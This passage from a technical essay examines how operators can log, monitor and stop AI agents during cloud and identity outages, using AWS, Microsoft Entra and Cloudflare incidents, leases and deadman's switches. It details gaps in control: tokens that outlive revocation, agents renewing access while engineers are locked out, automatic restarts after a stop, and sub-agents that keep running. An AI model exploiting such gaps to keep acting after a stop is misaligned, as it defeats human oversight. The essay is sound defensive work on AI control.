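| Stop producing records | Continues | Ends at the failure |
| Switch to another logging system | Continues | Continues, perhaps in less detail |
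| Reject or delay network traffic above a limit | Slows down or loses some requests | Less likely to overflow |
| Shut down partly, or run with reduced functions | Does only some of its work | Misses less activity |
| Shut down fully | Stops | Little or nothing new to miss |

Shutdown is an optional addition to the basic control, and it applies only when no other logging system is available. NIST also allows for a warning before storage fills up, which gives staff a chance to act before logging fails.

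Windows has a setting that halts the computer when it can't log a security event. The setting is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Audit*. If it is on, the halt typically happens when the log is full and Windows isn't allowed to overwrite old entries. An administrator then has to sign in, clear the log and reset the option. Microsoft warns that an attacker could force a shutdown by flooding the log, and that the abrupt halt could damage data beyond repair.

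The halt can also fail. Microsoft acknowledged that computers running Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 with the setting switched on kept running when the disk that held the log was full. Windows treated a full disk as a different event from a full log, so the setting didn't take effect. Microsoft issued a fix, but an administrator who had tested only a full log wouldn't have found the problem.

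When the Linux kernel's audit system fails, the kernel can drop the record silently, write a message to the system log or stop the machine, depending on a setting. It writes a message by default, though *auditctl(8)* suggests that secure environments will probably want the machine to stop. Grubb (2013) explains in *What constitutes -f failure?*, a reply on the audit software's mailing list, that this setting covers only faults in the kernel. The separate program that saves records to disk has its own rules.

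For low disk space, those rules range from doing nothing to halting the computer. If the rule is to suspend logging, the program keeps running but stops writing to disk, according to Debian. A machine could therefore keep running without a record after its disk fills, even if an administrator had set the kernel to stop it on any audit failure.

Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* argues for halting in high-security settings, on the grounds that some systems are too sensitive to run without a record. But the shutdown may do more harm than the missing record. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists rules that differ by system. Application servers must shut down by default unless availability is an overriding concern, whereas login services must store records locally until communication returns. The list gives no reason for the difference,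 but a login service that shut down would lock out everyone who depends on it, including the people trying to repair the log.

Leaving aside any legal duty to keep logs, a partial shutdown seems better for a coding agent. Until logging returned, the agent could do only the work that Claude Code still does when its classifier is down. That work is mostly in project files, where people can more easily reverse mistakes.

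The logs in Grafana's AI observability service may contain private information. According to Grafana Labs' *Set up guards*, customers can have the service remove sensitive text from records of an AI's activity before storing them. If the service can't load the customer's redaction rules, it uses the last ones it loaded. If it has no rules to apply, it rejects the records with an error and tells the sender to try again later.

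Grafana calls this failing closed, and it protects privacy because the service never stores unredacted text. But the AI keeps running while its records are blocked, so for oversight the result is the same as failing open. The rejected records are only delayed if the sender keeps them and tries again, but the operator loses them if the sender gives up or its buffer overflows. Grafana's separate checks on requests to the model also fail open by default, so a wider fault could let an agent work with neither a live check nor a stored record.

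### Noticing silence

With a missing-heartbeat alarm, each machine sends a small record at regular intervals, say once a minute, and a system elsewhere raises an alarm if none arrives for three minutes. Microsoft took more than two days to detect its failure in 2024. An alarm of this kind might have detected the first frozen program within minutes.

A heartbeat would have exposed Microsoft's failure only if it had travelled with the logs. The uploading part of the program froze while the rest worked normally, so a heartbeat sent by another part would have kept arriving and falsely reassured staff. Heartbeats also miss partial losses. Numbering the records can reveal these, because if record 1,041 follows record 1,038, two are missing. The Linux audit system provides a cruder check by counting the records it discards when its queue is full.

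Neither method would reveal an action that the software never logged, as happened in Copilot Studio. Staff can find such gaps by carrying out a harmless test action, such as deleting a branch made for the purpose, and checking that its record arrives and that the right alert reaches the phone of the person who should receive it.

The alarm itself needs power, a working timer, a network connection and a way to reach someone. PagerDuty's API would probably have rejected an alert sent at the worst point of the August 2025 outage. A second alarm can cover for the first if it runs elsewhere and uses another notification provider. A broken link between the agent and the alarm can also cause a false alarm, because it looks the same as a dead agent. People who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

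A second log store can keep the evidence and help reveal gaps, provided the faults likely to stop the first store won't also stop the second. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) discusses a Microsoft security product that received incomplete sign-in data for nine months. Entra still had its own records, so customers could fill the gaps if they hadn't deleted the older ones. The missing data may also have distorted the baseline for normal behaviour that the product learns from past records. A delayed monitor that learns this way could keep making mistakes after the logs return.

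Several copies of a log can all have gaps if they come through one channel. In Microsoft's 2024 failure, several security products received Entra's records through Azure Monitor, so the gaps appeared in those products too. Copies stored in the same location can also fail together. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes nearly seven hours of errors and delays in July 2024 that affected both its log service and two services customers use to run software. An agent that ran on one of those two services and kept its logs in the log service would have had trouble with both.

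NIST recommends keeping audit records on a physically separate system, mainly so that an intruder who takes over one machine can't alter its logs. A second server in the same rack would satisfy this but could lose power along with the first. Keeping the second copy with a monitoring company exposes it to that company's outages, as Datadog's customers found in 2023.

The best protection is for the agent's machine to send each record directly to both stores, over different networks and with different credentials. Both copies still depend on the machine writing the record. Someone also has to compare the stores regularly, or missing records will go unnoticed until an investigator needs them.

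## Sending a stop command through failing cloud and identity systems

Suppose the alert about the deleted branches reaches an engineer, who decides to stop the agent. The engineer can terminate its machine, remove its permissions or revoke its credentials. All three usually require the control plane, but the agent can keep running without it.

According to AWS's *Static stability*, a machine rented through EC2 can also start again after a reboot without the control plane. AWS counts listing and describing resources as control-plane work, so during an outage the engineer may be unable to look up which machine the agent is on.

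AWS advises customers to plan recoveries that need as few changes as possible. This advice is little help to an engineer trying to stop an agent, because stopping it is a change.

### Permissions on AWS

AWS checks every request against a system of identities and permissions called IAM. A single IAM control plane in Northern Virginia serves all of AWS's commercial regions and sends each one a read-only copy of the settings, which the region uses to authorize requests. If the control plane fails, the regions keep applying the last settings they received. According to AWS's *Appendix A*, existing users and roles can still log in and act, but attempts to create, change or delete them may fail. An agent that had permission to delete branches before the fault therefore still has it.

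A network failure that cuts regions off from each other has much the same effect. AWS describes what customers can expect:

- Long-term access keys, which software uses to identify itself, keep working indefinitely within a region.
- Software can obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours.
- Administrators may be unable to add, change or remove users and permissions, and changes they made shortly beforehand may not have arrived.
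- People who log in with a physical security key may be unable to complete that step.

Temporary credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An agent that obtained a 12-hour credential at the end of those 24 hours could still be working 36 hours after the regions lost contact.

AWS can't cancel a temporary credential after issuing it, but it checks the credential's permissions at every use (AWS, *Permissions for temporary security credentials*). An administrator can therefore cut off an agent by attaching a policy to its role that denies all actions to existing sessions. Attaching the policy changes the role, so it requires a working IAM control plane. The policy doesn't apply to sessions started afterwards (AWS, *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*), so an agent that can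 assume the role again regains access.

Preparing the policy in advance only partly removes this dependency. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* suggests writing a policy that names no user, then adding the user's name in an emergency. That edit goes through AWS Organizations, the service for managing a company's accounts, whose control plane is also in Northern Virginia.

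### The outage of October 2025

A large outage in that region tested this design. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, one copy of a program that updates DNS records applied an old set of addresses for DynamoDB, and another copy deleted that set because it was out of date. DynamoDB then had no address in Northern Virginia, so nothing could open a new connection to it there. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 AM.

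Machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout the event, which lasted until 2:20 PM. An agent on one of them could have kept working the whole time, as long as it didn't need a failed service.

AWS's control over those machines was disrupted more. A management system holds what AWS calls a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking in every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire. An expired lease doesn't stop anything, so customers' machines kept running, but the server needed a new lease before any of them could change state. Taken literally, that requirement would have blocked stop commands too. However, AWS reports errors and failed launches, not failed terminations, and it refers to terminations during the event, so at least some stops must have gone through.

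When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew all its leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this and didn't finish renewing the leases until 5:28 AM. An agent that kept its task list in DynamoDB could have resumed about three hours before AWS regained full control of the servers.

Many IAM users also couldn't sign in to AWS's web console until 1:25 AM, and some sign-ins failed in other regions. STS, the service that issues temporary credentials, returned errors in Northern Virginia until 1:19 AM and again from 8:31 to 9:59 AM. AWS describes STS as a data-plane service that doesn't depend on the IAM control plane. STS still failed, first because it depended on DynamoDB and later because it depended on load balancers that were failing. Separating the two planes protects the data plane from faults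 in the control plane, but not from faults in systems that both planes use.

The STS errors could have hindered the engineer by preventing staff from getting new temporary credentials, or helped by preventing an agent from replacing credentials that had just expired.

Customers who wanted AWS to help couldn't open a support case until 2:40 AM. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with wrong information, so the site turned legitimate customers away.

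The software company HashiCorp runs HCP Vault, a service that stores passwords and keys for other software. *How resilient is HCP Vault during real AWS regional outages?* reports that on the same night, the service's control plane, in Northern Virginia, had errors, while customers' own clusters, including those on Microsoft's cloud, stayed up without interruption. An agent could have continued to collect its keys from Vault. The errors affected functions including fetching audit logs, though HashiCorp says no customer reported trouble with everyday administration. Deleting a stored key should have worked because the cluster handles it, but that wouldn't have affected an agent that had already read the key.

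### Six ways to stop an agent

The engineer can act at several points between the agent's software and the network. The delays below are for a working system. Those for the orchestrator and the machine are typical rather than documented figures.

| Route | What has to work | Usual delay | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application flag | The store that holds the flag, and software that checks it | Until the next check, plus the life of any cached copy | Scripts the agent has already started |
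| API key | The issuer's key-management system | Until the issuer's servers learn of the change, often minutes | The agent's process, and anything that uses another key |
| Identity revocation | The identity provider, and services that check for revocations | Up to 15 minutes for some services, otherwise until the token expires | Work that needs no new token |
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator's control plane, and its link to the machine | Seconds to minutes | Agents outside that cluster |
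| Machine termination | The cloud's control plane | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other machines |
| Network block | The firewall's control system, and its link to the devices that enforce it | Seconds to minutes | Anything the agent can do locally |

Every route also needs a person or a monitor with valid credentials. If the company has one login system and it fails, having six routes may be no better than having one.

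**An application flag** is a setting that the agent's software reads before each action. If someone has set it to "stop", the software refuses to continue. OpenAI's Control Room works similarly when a job requests model output. On AWS, the flag could be a small file in the storage service S3, because AWS treats reading and writing such files as data-plane work. Reading a DynamoDB table is also data-plane work, but DynamoDB would have been a poor choice in October 2025 because the software couldn't have found the table.

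If the software can't read the flag, it can fail open, which disables the stop, or fail closed, which halts every agent. The flag also doesn't work if a fault makes the agent's software skip the check. Services that the agent connects to can refuse it instead. Microsoft advises application owners to make sure their applications can reject login tokens that are still valid. A code server with that ability can block the agent even if the agent's software never checks the flag.

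**An API key** identifies the agent to a model provider or a tool. Deleting the key should make later requests fail, but only once the deletion reaches the issuer's servers. On AWS, permission changes may take a few minutes to spread, and deleting an access key requires the IAM control plane. If the control plane is down, the key keeps working. If several programs share a key, deleting it stops all of them, so staff may hesitate to delete it.

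### Revoking a login that is still valid

**Identity revocation** instructs the identity provider to stop authenticating the agent. Microsoft's Entra issues access tokens, which software presents to the services it uses, and refresh tokens, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Without a faster revocation mechanism, a service accepts an access token until the token expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) notes that an administrator who revokes a user's sessions cancels only the refresh tokens. The access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

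How much an agent can do in that time is easy to calculate:

further actions = time left on the token ÷ time between actions

If the token has 60 minutes left when the administrator revokes access, an agent acting every five seconds can take 720 more actions.

| Time until access ends | Further actions at one every five seconds |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds, the longest delay in Control Room | 7 |
| 10 minutes, the shortest token life Microsoft lets customers set | 120 |
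| 15 minutes | 180 |
| 60 minutes | 720 |
| 90 minutes | 1,080 |
| 28 hours | 20,160 |

The ten-minute minimum comes from Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*. With short token lifetimes, the agent and its users need the identity provider more often and lose access sooner when it is down. *Continuous access evaluation* reports that Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

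Under Microsoft's alternative, continuous access evaluation, Entra notifies a service when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, and the service then rejects the token early. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but says it may take up to 15 minutes. In exchange, the token can last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer tokens aren't necessarily good. If the notification never arrived, the agent in the example could take 20,160 more actions before its token expired.

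Even when everything works, removing an account from a group or changing an access policy can take up to a day to have an effect. An administrator who needs a faster result should also revoke the sessions.

This system protects software less than it protects people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it can reject software's requests early only if they go to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and developers have opted in. It doesn't cover managed identities, the logins Azure creates and maintains for software running there. A Microsoft Tech Community user (2022), citing Microsoft's documentation at the time, said a managed identity's token could last up to 24 hours, which would give the agent time for 17,280 more actions.

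Entra now has a separate type of identity for AI agents. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable one agent, or the blueprint a company uses to create several. Either step prevents the affected agents from authenticating and receiving new tokens. Microsoft doesn't promise that either step cancels tokens the agents already hold, so it is safest to assume those tokens remain valid until they expire.

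The administrator can also block every agent in the organisation with an access policy. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities* confirms that Entra applies such policies when an agent requests a token. Microsoft recommends testing them first in report-only mode, which records what a policy would block without blocking it. Its step-by-step instructions leave the new policy in that mode, so someone following them for the first time during an emergency could complete every step without stopping any agents.

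### When Entra is down

Microsoft added a backup for Entra in 2021. Virtualization Review's *Resilient Identity Foundation* (2026) describes it as having its own infrastructure and network paths. During an outage, the backup can extend existing sessions but can't start new ones, and administrators can't create accounts or change group memberships.

Who keeps access depends on the type of identity and on recent activity, according to Microsoft's *Backup authentication system*:

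| Who needs a new token during the outage | Does the backup cover them? |
|---|---|
| An engineer who used the same application on the same device in the past three days | Usually |
| An engineer who opens the administration site for the first time in a week | No |
| An agent on Azure that uses a managed identity | Yes |
| An agent with an ordinary software login, called a service principal | No |

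The second and third rows are a bad combination for oversight, because the agent can renew its access while the engineer on call can't log in to withdraw it. An agent with a service principal eventually loses access during the outage, because its token expires and it can't get another. Microsoft lists only users and managed identities as protected, so agents with the newer agent identities may lose access as well.

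Microsoft's *Resilience defaults* explains that the backup also can't look up current group memberships, roles or risk levels, so by default it uses the data Entra had when the session began. It does receive the same revocation notices as continuous access evaluation, and it keeps blocking users whose access an administrator has already revoked. Microsoft doesn't say whether an administrator can issue a new revocation while the main service is unavailable.

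Customers can turn off the use of old information for a particular policy. The backup then denies access to both the agent and staff whenever it can't check a condition. If the policy applies to a group, the backup can't check who is in the group, so it blocks everyone, including people outside it.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether its backup system extends sessions when a policy requires a fresh login every hour or so. The page on resilience defaults describes the backup as extending these sessions, but the page on the backup system lists such policies among those that don't support it. An operator who relies on forced logins to limit an agent can't easily find out which is true, because Microsoft doesn't let customers rehearse an outage and its own monthly tests don't include every customer.

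### Orchestrators, machines and networks

An **orchestrator**, such as Kubernetes, starts copies of a program, places them on machines and replaces those that fail. To stop an agent, an engineer tells the orchestrator to run no copies, and it passes the instruction to the machines. In December 2024, OpenAI's engineers lost the ability to do this in most of the company's large clusters. For more than 14 hours in October 2025, customers of AWS's container services had trouble starting containers and resizing clusters. AWS doesn't report whether stopping containers was also harder.

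**Machine termination** doesn't depend on the agent's software working correctly, and it ends everything running on that machine, including scripts the agent left behind. It also destroys anything held only in the machine's memory, such as log records waiting for upload. Termination requires a working cloud control plane and an account with permission to use it. An engineer who can still log in to the machine may be able to shut it down from inside, although in October 2025 EC2 might not have registered the change correctly while the lease was missing.

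**A network block** leaves the agent running but prevents it from reaching other systems. How quickly a block takes effect depends on how the provider distributes new rules. A new security rule at Cloudflare normally reaches 90% of servers within seconds, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). During the October 2025 AWS outage, the system that distributes network settings built up a backlog and didn't return to normal until 10:36 AM. AWS describes the delay only for machines that were starting or had stopped, so it's unclear whether a new blocking rule for a running machine would also have been slow. A block that is too broad also cuts off the agent's logs and any later stop command.

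### Restarts that undo the stop

Cloud software often treats a stopped program as a fault. AWS tells customers that they are responsible for making their systems recover automatically, with tools such as Auto Scaling, which keeps a chosen number of machines running. If the engineer terminates the agent's machine but leaves that number at one, Auto Scaling starts another. The new machine may load the agent's saved task and resume it.

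An outage can delay the replacement of a terminated machine until people have stopped watching for it. Suppose the engineer had managed to terminate the agent's machine at 1:00 AM on 20 October 2025. A replacement couldn't have started then, because launches were failing. Once launches began to succeed, the next attempt to start a replacement could have brought the agent back, hours after the engineer had closed the case.

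Amazon Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had a delay of this kind. When the credentials on some of its machines expired, its automation tried to replace the machines but couldn't launch new ones. The replacements waited in a queue that began to clear at 2:46 PM, and engineers finished restoring the affected clusters at 4:05 AM the next day. Customers wanted these replacements, but automation could also bring back an agent that someone had stopped on purpose.

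Failover across regions creates a similar problem, because a standby copy that starts whenever the main agent stops responding will start after a deliberate stop as well as after a crash. Work queues can also restart an agent, since many hand an unfinished task to another worker if the first one disappears. During the October outage, AWS held back some queued work for its Lambda service, which runs programs in response to events, and cleared the backlog by 2:15 PM. If one of those events had been an instruction to start an agent, the agent would have started as the backlog cleared.

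The engineer therefore needs to change the automation's target state before ending the process, by setting the number of copies to zero, disabling the standby and removing the task from the queue. Each of these steps may need a control plane. AWS's engineers had to do something similar at 9:36 AM, when they turned off an automatic failover that was removing healthy load balancers from service. A simpler safeguard is to have every new copy read the application flag first, so that a restarted agent stops again automatically.

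### Sub-agents with their own access

Reid and colleagues describe how terminating a supervisor agent can leave the sub-agents it launched running. The problem is larger when each sub-agent has its own token. Suppose the supervisor launched five sub-agents, each with 60 minutes left on its token and each acting every five seconds. Revoking only the supervisor's access stops none of them. Even if the administrator blocks all five from getting new tokens, they can still take 5 × 720 = 3,600 actions before their current tokens expire.

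Entra's blueprints make it easier to find and block such a group of agents. Microsoft's *Agent identities* explains that the agents hold no credentials and that the blueprint obtains tokens for them. Disabling the blueprint therefore stops all the agents under it from getting new tokens. According to Microsoft's *Agent identity deletion*, deleting a blueprint also removes its agents' identities, which administrators can reverse within 30 days.

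The blueprint helps only if the supervisor created its sub-agents under that blueprint. Some older agents have ordinary service principals instead, so the administrator has to find them separately. An agent may also delegate work to another company's agent, which the first company can't stop on its own. This is why Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs from those that several share. The engineer would have to ask the other company to stop its agent, possibly during an outage that affects both companies.

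### Cloudflare's two outages in late 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, protects them from attacks, and lets customers control who reaches their internal tools. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its dashboard and some related interfaces were partly or wholly unavailable for an hour on 12 September 2025. It continued to serve stored copies of websites, and customers' sites stayed up, but changing their settings was difficult or impossible.

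The outage on 18 November was much larger. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a change in database permissions. The change doubled the size of a file used by an AI model that distinguishes bots from people. The file exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that carries customers' traffic.

The dashboard mostly worked, but its login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Most customers couldn't log in between 11:30 and 13:10 UTC. They had trouble again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard. Customers who had already logged in, or whose software had a service token, didn't need Turnstile.

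In Cloudflare Access, which controls entry to companies' internal tools, existing sessions likewise continued, but most new logins failed until 13:05. Changes to its settings failed or spread very slowly, so a company might have been unable to cut off an agent that was using its tools through an existing session. But the outage also disrupted much of Cloudflare's ordinary traffic, so the agent would probably have had trouble reaching some of its tools.

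Prince's planned remedies included more global kill switches, which turn off a misbehaving feature everywhere at once. Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch caused the next outage.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers against a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers decided to turn it off. According to Cloudflare (2025), they followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked several times before. But nobody had ever used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. Because those results didn't exist, it returned an error for every affected request.

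The bug had been in the code for years. The switch spread the change to the whole network within seconds, and the outage affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers reversed the change, and service returned after about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as a case where a system meant to improve reliability caused a failure.

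The kill switch turned off the testing tool, but the damage came from other software that assumed the tool would always be there. Other systems can depend on an AI agent in the same way. If a payment system expects an agent's verdict on every transaction, stopping the agent could stop the payments or let them through unchecked. A company needs to test its stop command on each type of agent it runs, together with the systems around it, because success with one type is weak evidence that the command will work safely on another.

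According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company now releases most of its internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if problems appear. These measures would have limited both outages, but a stop command released in stages would leave some agents running for longer. A company could keep a fast route for a command that can only stop agents, and send every other change through the slower process.

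### Preparing a stop that works in an outage

AWS recommends creating an emergency administrator account in advance, with its password, access keys and permissions already set up, and storing the credentials in a physical or digital vault. Creating the account or adding its permissions during an outage would require the IAM control plane, which may be down.

The access keys are worth having as well as the password, since many people couldn't sign in to the console during October 2025. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a guide by an AWS expert, also recommends that staff point their command-line tools at regional login services, because the default may connect to Northern Virginia. It warns against making AWS's single sign-on service the only way for operators to log in.

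An emergency account lets the engineer log in but doesn't repair the control plane. While IAM is impaired, the engineer may be able to terminate a machine but not change the agent's permissions. The account is also a security risk because it has broad permissions and its keys don't expire. AWS generally advises customers to use temporary credentials instead. If the digital vault uses the company's normal login system, the engineer can't retrieve the emergency credentials when that system fails.

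Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a failure of those products could lock out the people trying to repair them. Before its outages, the company had emergency routes, but only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to only some of the tools. It has now built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using the emergency routes on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare hasn't published how long the staff took or whether every route worked.

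Some stop routes use only the data plane. One is a flag in storage. Another is AWS's Application Recovery Controller, a set of switches for redirecting traffic between copies of an application. Its data plane runs in five regions, and AWS recommends operating the switches from the command line during an emergency. Customers should write down the five regional addresses beforehand, because looking them up requires the control plane.

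AWS designed these switches to keep websites available, but a company could use one to direct an agent away from the server that gives it access to its tools. The switch works by changing DNS answers, so an agent that has stored the old address or has a connection open may keep using the server. OpenAI's services ran on stored DNS answers for up to 20 minutes in 2024, long enough for the agent in the earlier example to take 240 actions. The company should also set the server to reject the agent's requests.

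Permissions can depend on the data plane too. AWS suggests writing a fixed policy that grants access only to sessions with a certain label, which the identity provider attaches at login. The company would then withdraw an agent's access by no longer attaching the label, without changing the policy. This would block the agent's next session but not the current one.

A separate management network, which carries only administrators' commands, should stay usable when customers' traffic overwhelms the main network. AWS has a similar internal network, which also hosts its authorisation services, but that network became congested in December 2021. Because the two networks were separate, customers' systems could keep running while commands to stop them failed. In a different outage, the separation might have prevented this.

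A second route into the management network, through another telecoms provider and with its own login system, would reduce that risk. It would also help staff who were locked out of their offices and usual tools by the outage. But this route only delivers the command to the system that has to enforce it. If that system is a failed control plane, the engineer has to find someone who can cut the machine's power or, if the agent's permission has an expiry time, wait for it to expire.

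## Systems that stop unless told to continue

A stop command needs a working network, login and control plane. Engineers can avoid this dependency by building a machine that runs only while it receives a signal or power, so that an outage that would have blocked a stop command stops the machine instead. They call this mechanism a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

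Railways once applied the same rule to people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt dangerous machines, describes a London railway's 1898 rule book. If a train stalled, its guard had to walk back along the line and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no other signal followed, treat the lack of one as a danger signal.

### Air brakes and control rods

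A train's air brakes work in four steps:

1. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train.
2. The pipe fills a small air tank on each car. While the pipe stays at full pressure, a valve on the car keeps the brakes off.
3. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe.
4. The falling pressure moves the valve on each car, and air from the car's own tank pushes the brake shoes against the wheels.

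If the train breaks in two, the brake pipe tears open and both halves brake. Nobody has to send a command, and each car already carries the compressed air it needs to brake.

However, air brakes hold only while they have enough air pressure. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. According to Perez, firefighters dealing with a fire in the lead locomotive then shut down its engine, following the railway's instructions, which left no running locomotive to supply air. The pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and killed 47 people. An AI system that stops safely but starts again after a reboot has the same weakness.

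Many nuclear reactors use gravity to shut down. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and electric coils hold the rods above the core. When the current stops, whether because an operator cut it or because the supply failed, the rods fall in and the chain reaction ends. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which describes one such reactor, classes the coils' power supply as not safety-related because the reactor doesn't need it to shut down.

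Rods can also fall unintentionally. WPTV's *Saint Lucie Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1 manually shut down* (2026) reports that on 13 August 2026, three rods dropped into the core of a reactor at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida while it was at full power, and operators then shut the reactor down by hand. The fuel kept giving off heat, which the plant removed by sending steam to a condenser. A system designed to stop easily will sometimes stop unnecessarily, and some work remains after it stops.

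### A lease for an agent

A lease gives an AI agent the same property as the brakes and the rods. Suppose an agent has a 10-minute lease, and its software asks a licence server for a renewal every 2 minutes. Each renewal resets the time left to 10 minutes. To stop the agent, the server stops renewing the lease, and no message has to reach the agent. Its last renewal was up to 2 minutes earlier, so it stops within 8 to 10 minutes.

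The same countdown begins if the licence server breaks down. An outage shorter than 8 minutes halts no agents, one of 8 to 10 minutes halts some, and one longer than 10 minutes halts them all. These figures assume that agents retry every few seconds after a failed renewal. If they instead retry only every two minutes, an outage of just over 6 minutes can halt some of them, because their next attempt comes too late.

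With quick retries, two rules follow:

longest time to stop = length of the lease

shortest outage that halts an agent = length of the lease − time between renewals

The table applies them to an agent that acts every five seconds and renews after a fifth of its lease.

| Lease | Longest time to stop | Actions in that time | Shortest outage that halts an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 12 | 48 seconds |
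| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 120 | 8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 720 | 48 minutes |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 4,320 | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 3 days | 3 days | 51,840 | 2 days 9 hours 36 minutes |

In October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia had no DNS address for 2 hours 37 minutes. A licence server that depended on it could not have renewed leases, so every agent on a lease of an hour or less would have stopped, while agents on six-hour leases would have kept running.

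Faster agents need shorter leases. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that an agent making 100 calls a second to other software can make about 6,000 unauthorised calls if its access is withdrawn 60 seconds late. A lease's length can also depend on what it permits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes letting an agent hold read permission for up to 60 minutes but write permission for only 20. The agent can give up either permission early, and the issuer withdraws it at the limit whether or not the agent cooperates.

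Something outside the agent has to enforce the limit, because a lease can expire without stopping the machine it covers. This happened in October 2025, when AWS's leases on its own servers expired and no customer's machine stopped as a result. If the agent's own program enforced the limit, a bug could disable it, or the agent could disable it by editing its own code. The software that serves the model, the tools the agent uses or the chip could enforce an AI lease instead.

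### What has to happen before a renewal

If the licence server renews every lease automatically, the engineer still has to get a stop command to it. During a login outage, the server could go on renewing the agent's lease while the engineer was locked out.

Renewals protect against an oversight failure only if they depend on oversight working. The server could, for example, renew a lease only if the monitor has reported in the past minute that it is receiving the agent's records and returning correct verdicts on test cases. If the monitor broke, the agent would then stop within 10 or 11 minutes.

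Engineers already use watchdog timers this way. A healthy program keeps resetting the timer before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts or halts the machine. For an AI agent, the monitor should reset the timer, because a misbehaving agent may still run normally and keep resetting it. The timer should also halt the agent rather than restart it, since a restarted agent may resume its task.

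Networks lose messages, so a timer that runs out after one missed report would cause many false stops. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, waits 2.5 reporting intervals before marking an agent as unreachable, which allows for one lost report and some delay. But the protocol doesn't stop the agent, which could still be working while cut off from the server. An operator who wants it to stop also needs a lease or a timer on the agent's side.

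If a person had to approve each renewal, at one every 2 minutes, a single agent would require 240 approvals in an eight-hour shift. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often tires people and leads them to grant broad, lasting approvals. It might be more workable for the monitor to renew the short lease and a person to renew a longer one, perhaps once a shift.

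### Sub-agents whose access lapses

In the earlier example, a supervisor's five sub-agents could take 3,600 actions after an administrator blocked them from getting new tokens. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes to shorten that time by tying each sub-agent's access to its supervisor:

1. The supervisor regularly issues a signed message, called a heartbeat, that includes the time.
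2. A sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat whenever it logs in to a service.
3. The service checks the signature and the age of the heartbeat, using a stored key and its own clock.
4. If someone stops the supervisor, the heartbeats end and services soon reject all its sub-agents.

Step 3 doesn't need a connection to the identity provider, so it works during an identity outage. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the longest delay is 40 seconds. Each of the five sub-agents could take 8 more actions in that time, or 40 in all. In one of Deochake's experiments, 49 agents arranged in four levels lost access within the predicted time.

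The method also ends access unintentionally when a supervisor crashes or a network link breaks, because the service cannot distinguish these failures from a deliberate stop. Deochake reduces these false stops with grace periods and several delivery routes, though a grace period also delays deliberate stops. The method stops only actions that need a login, so a script that is already running can finish.

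### Faulty clocks and shared licence servers

Suppose a lease expires at 10:10. If a fault sets the enforcing machine's clock back an hour, the agent gets an extra hour. If the clock jumps forward ten minutes, the agent may stop immediately. When many machines take the time from one faulty server, the same error affects all their agents at once.

Counting the time since the last renewal avoids most of this. A timer that is wrong by 50 parts in a million gains or loses 0.03 seconds in ten minutes. But some timers pause while a virtual machine is suspended, so an agent could resume a day later with eight minutes left on its lease. Deochake's method can't rely on elapsed time alone, because separate machines have to agree on how old a heartbeat is, so the 40-second limit holds only while their clocks stay closely synchronized.

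A shared licence server creates a risk of common-mode failure. If every agent in a company renews its lease there, one fault stops them all, including any that answer emergency calls or run the repair tools. Recovery may also be slow if every lease needs renewing at once, as happened at AWS in October 2025. Spreading out the renewals would reduce the rush.

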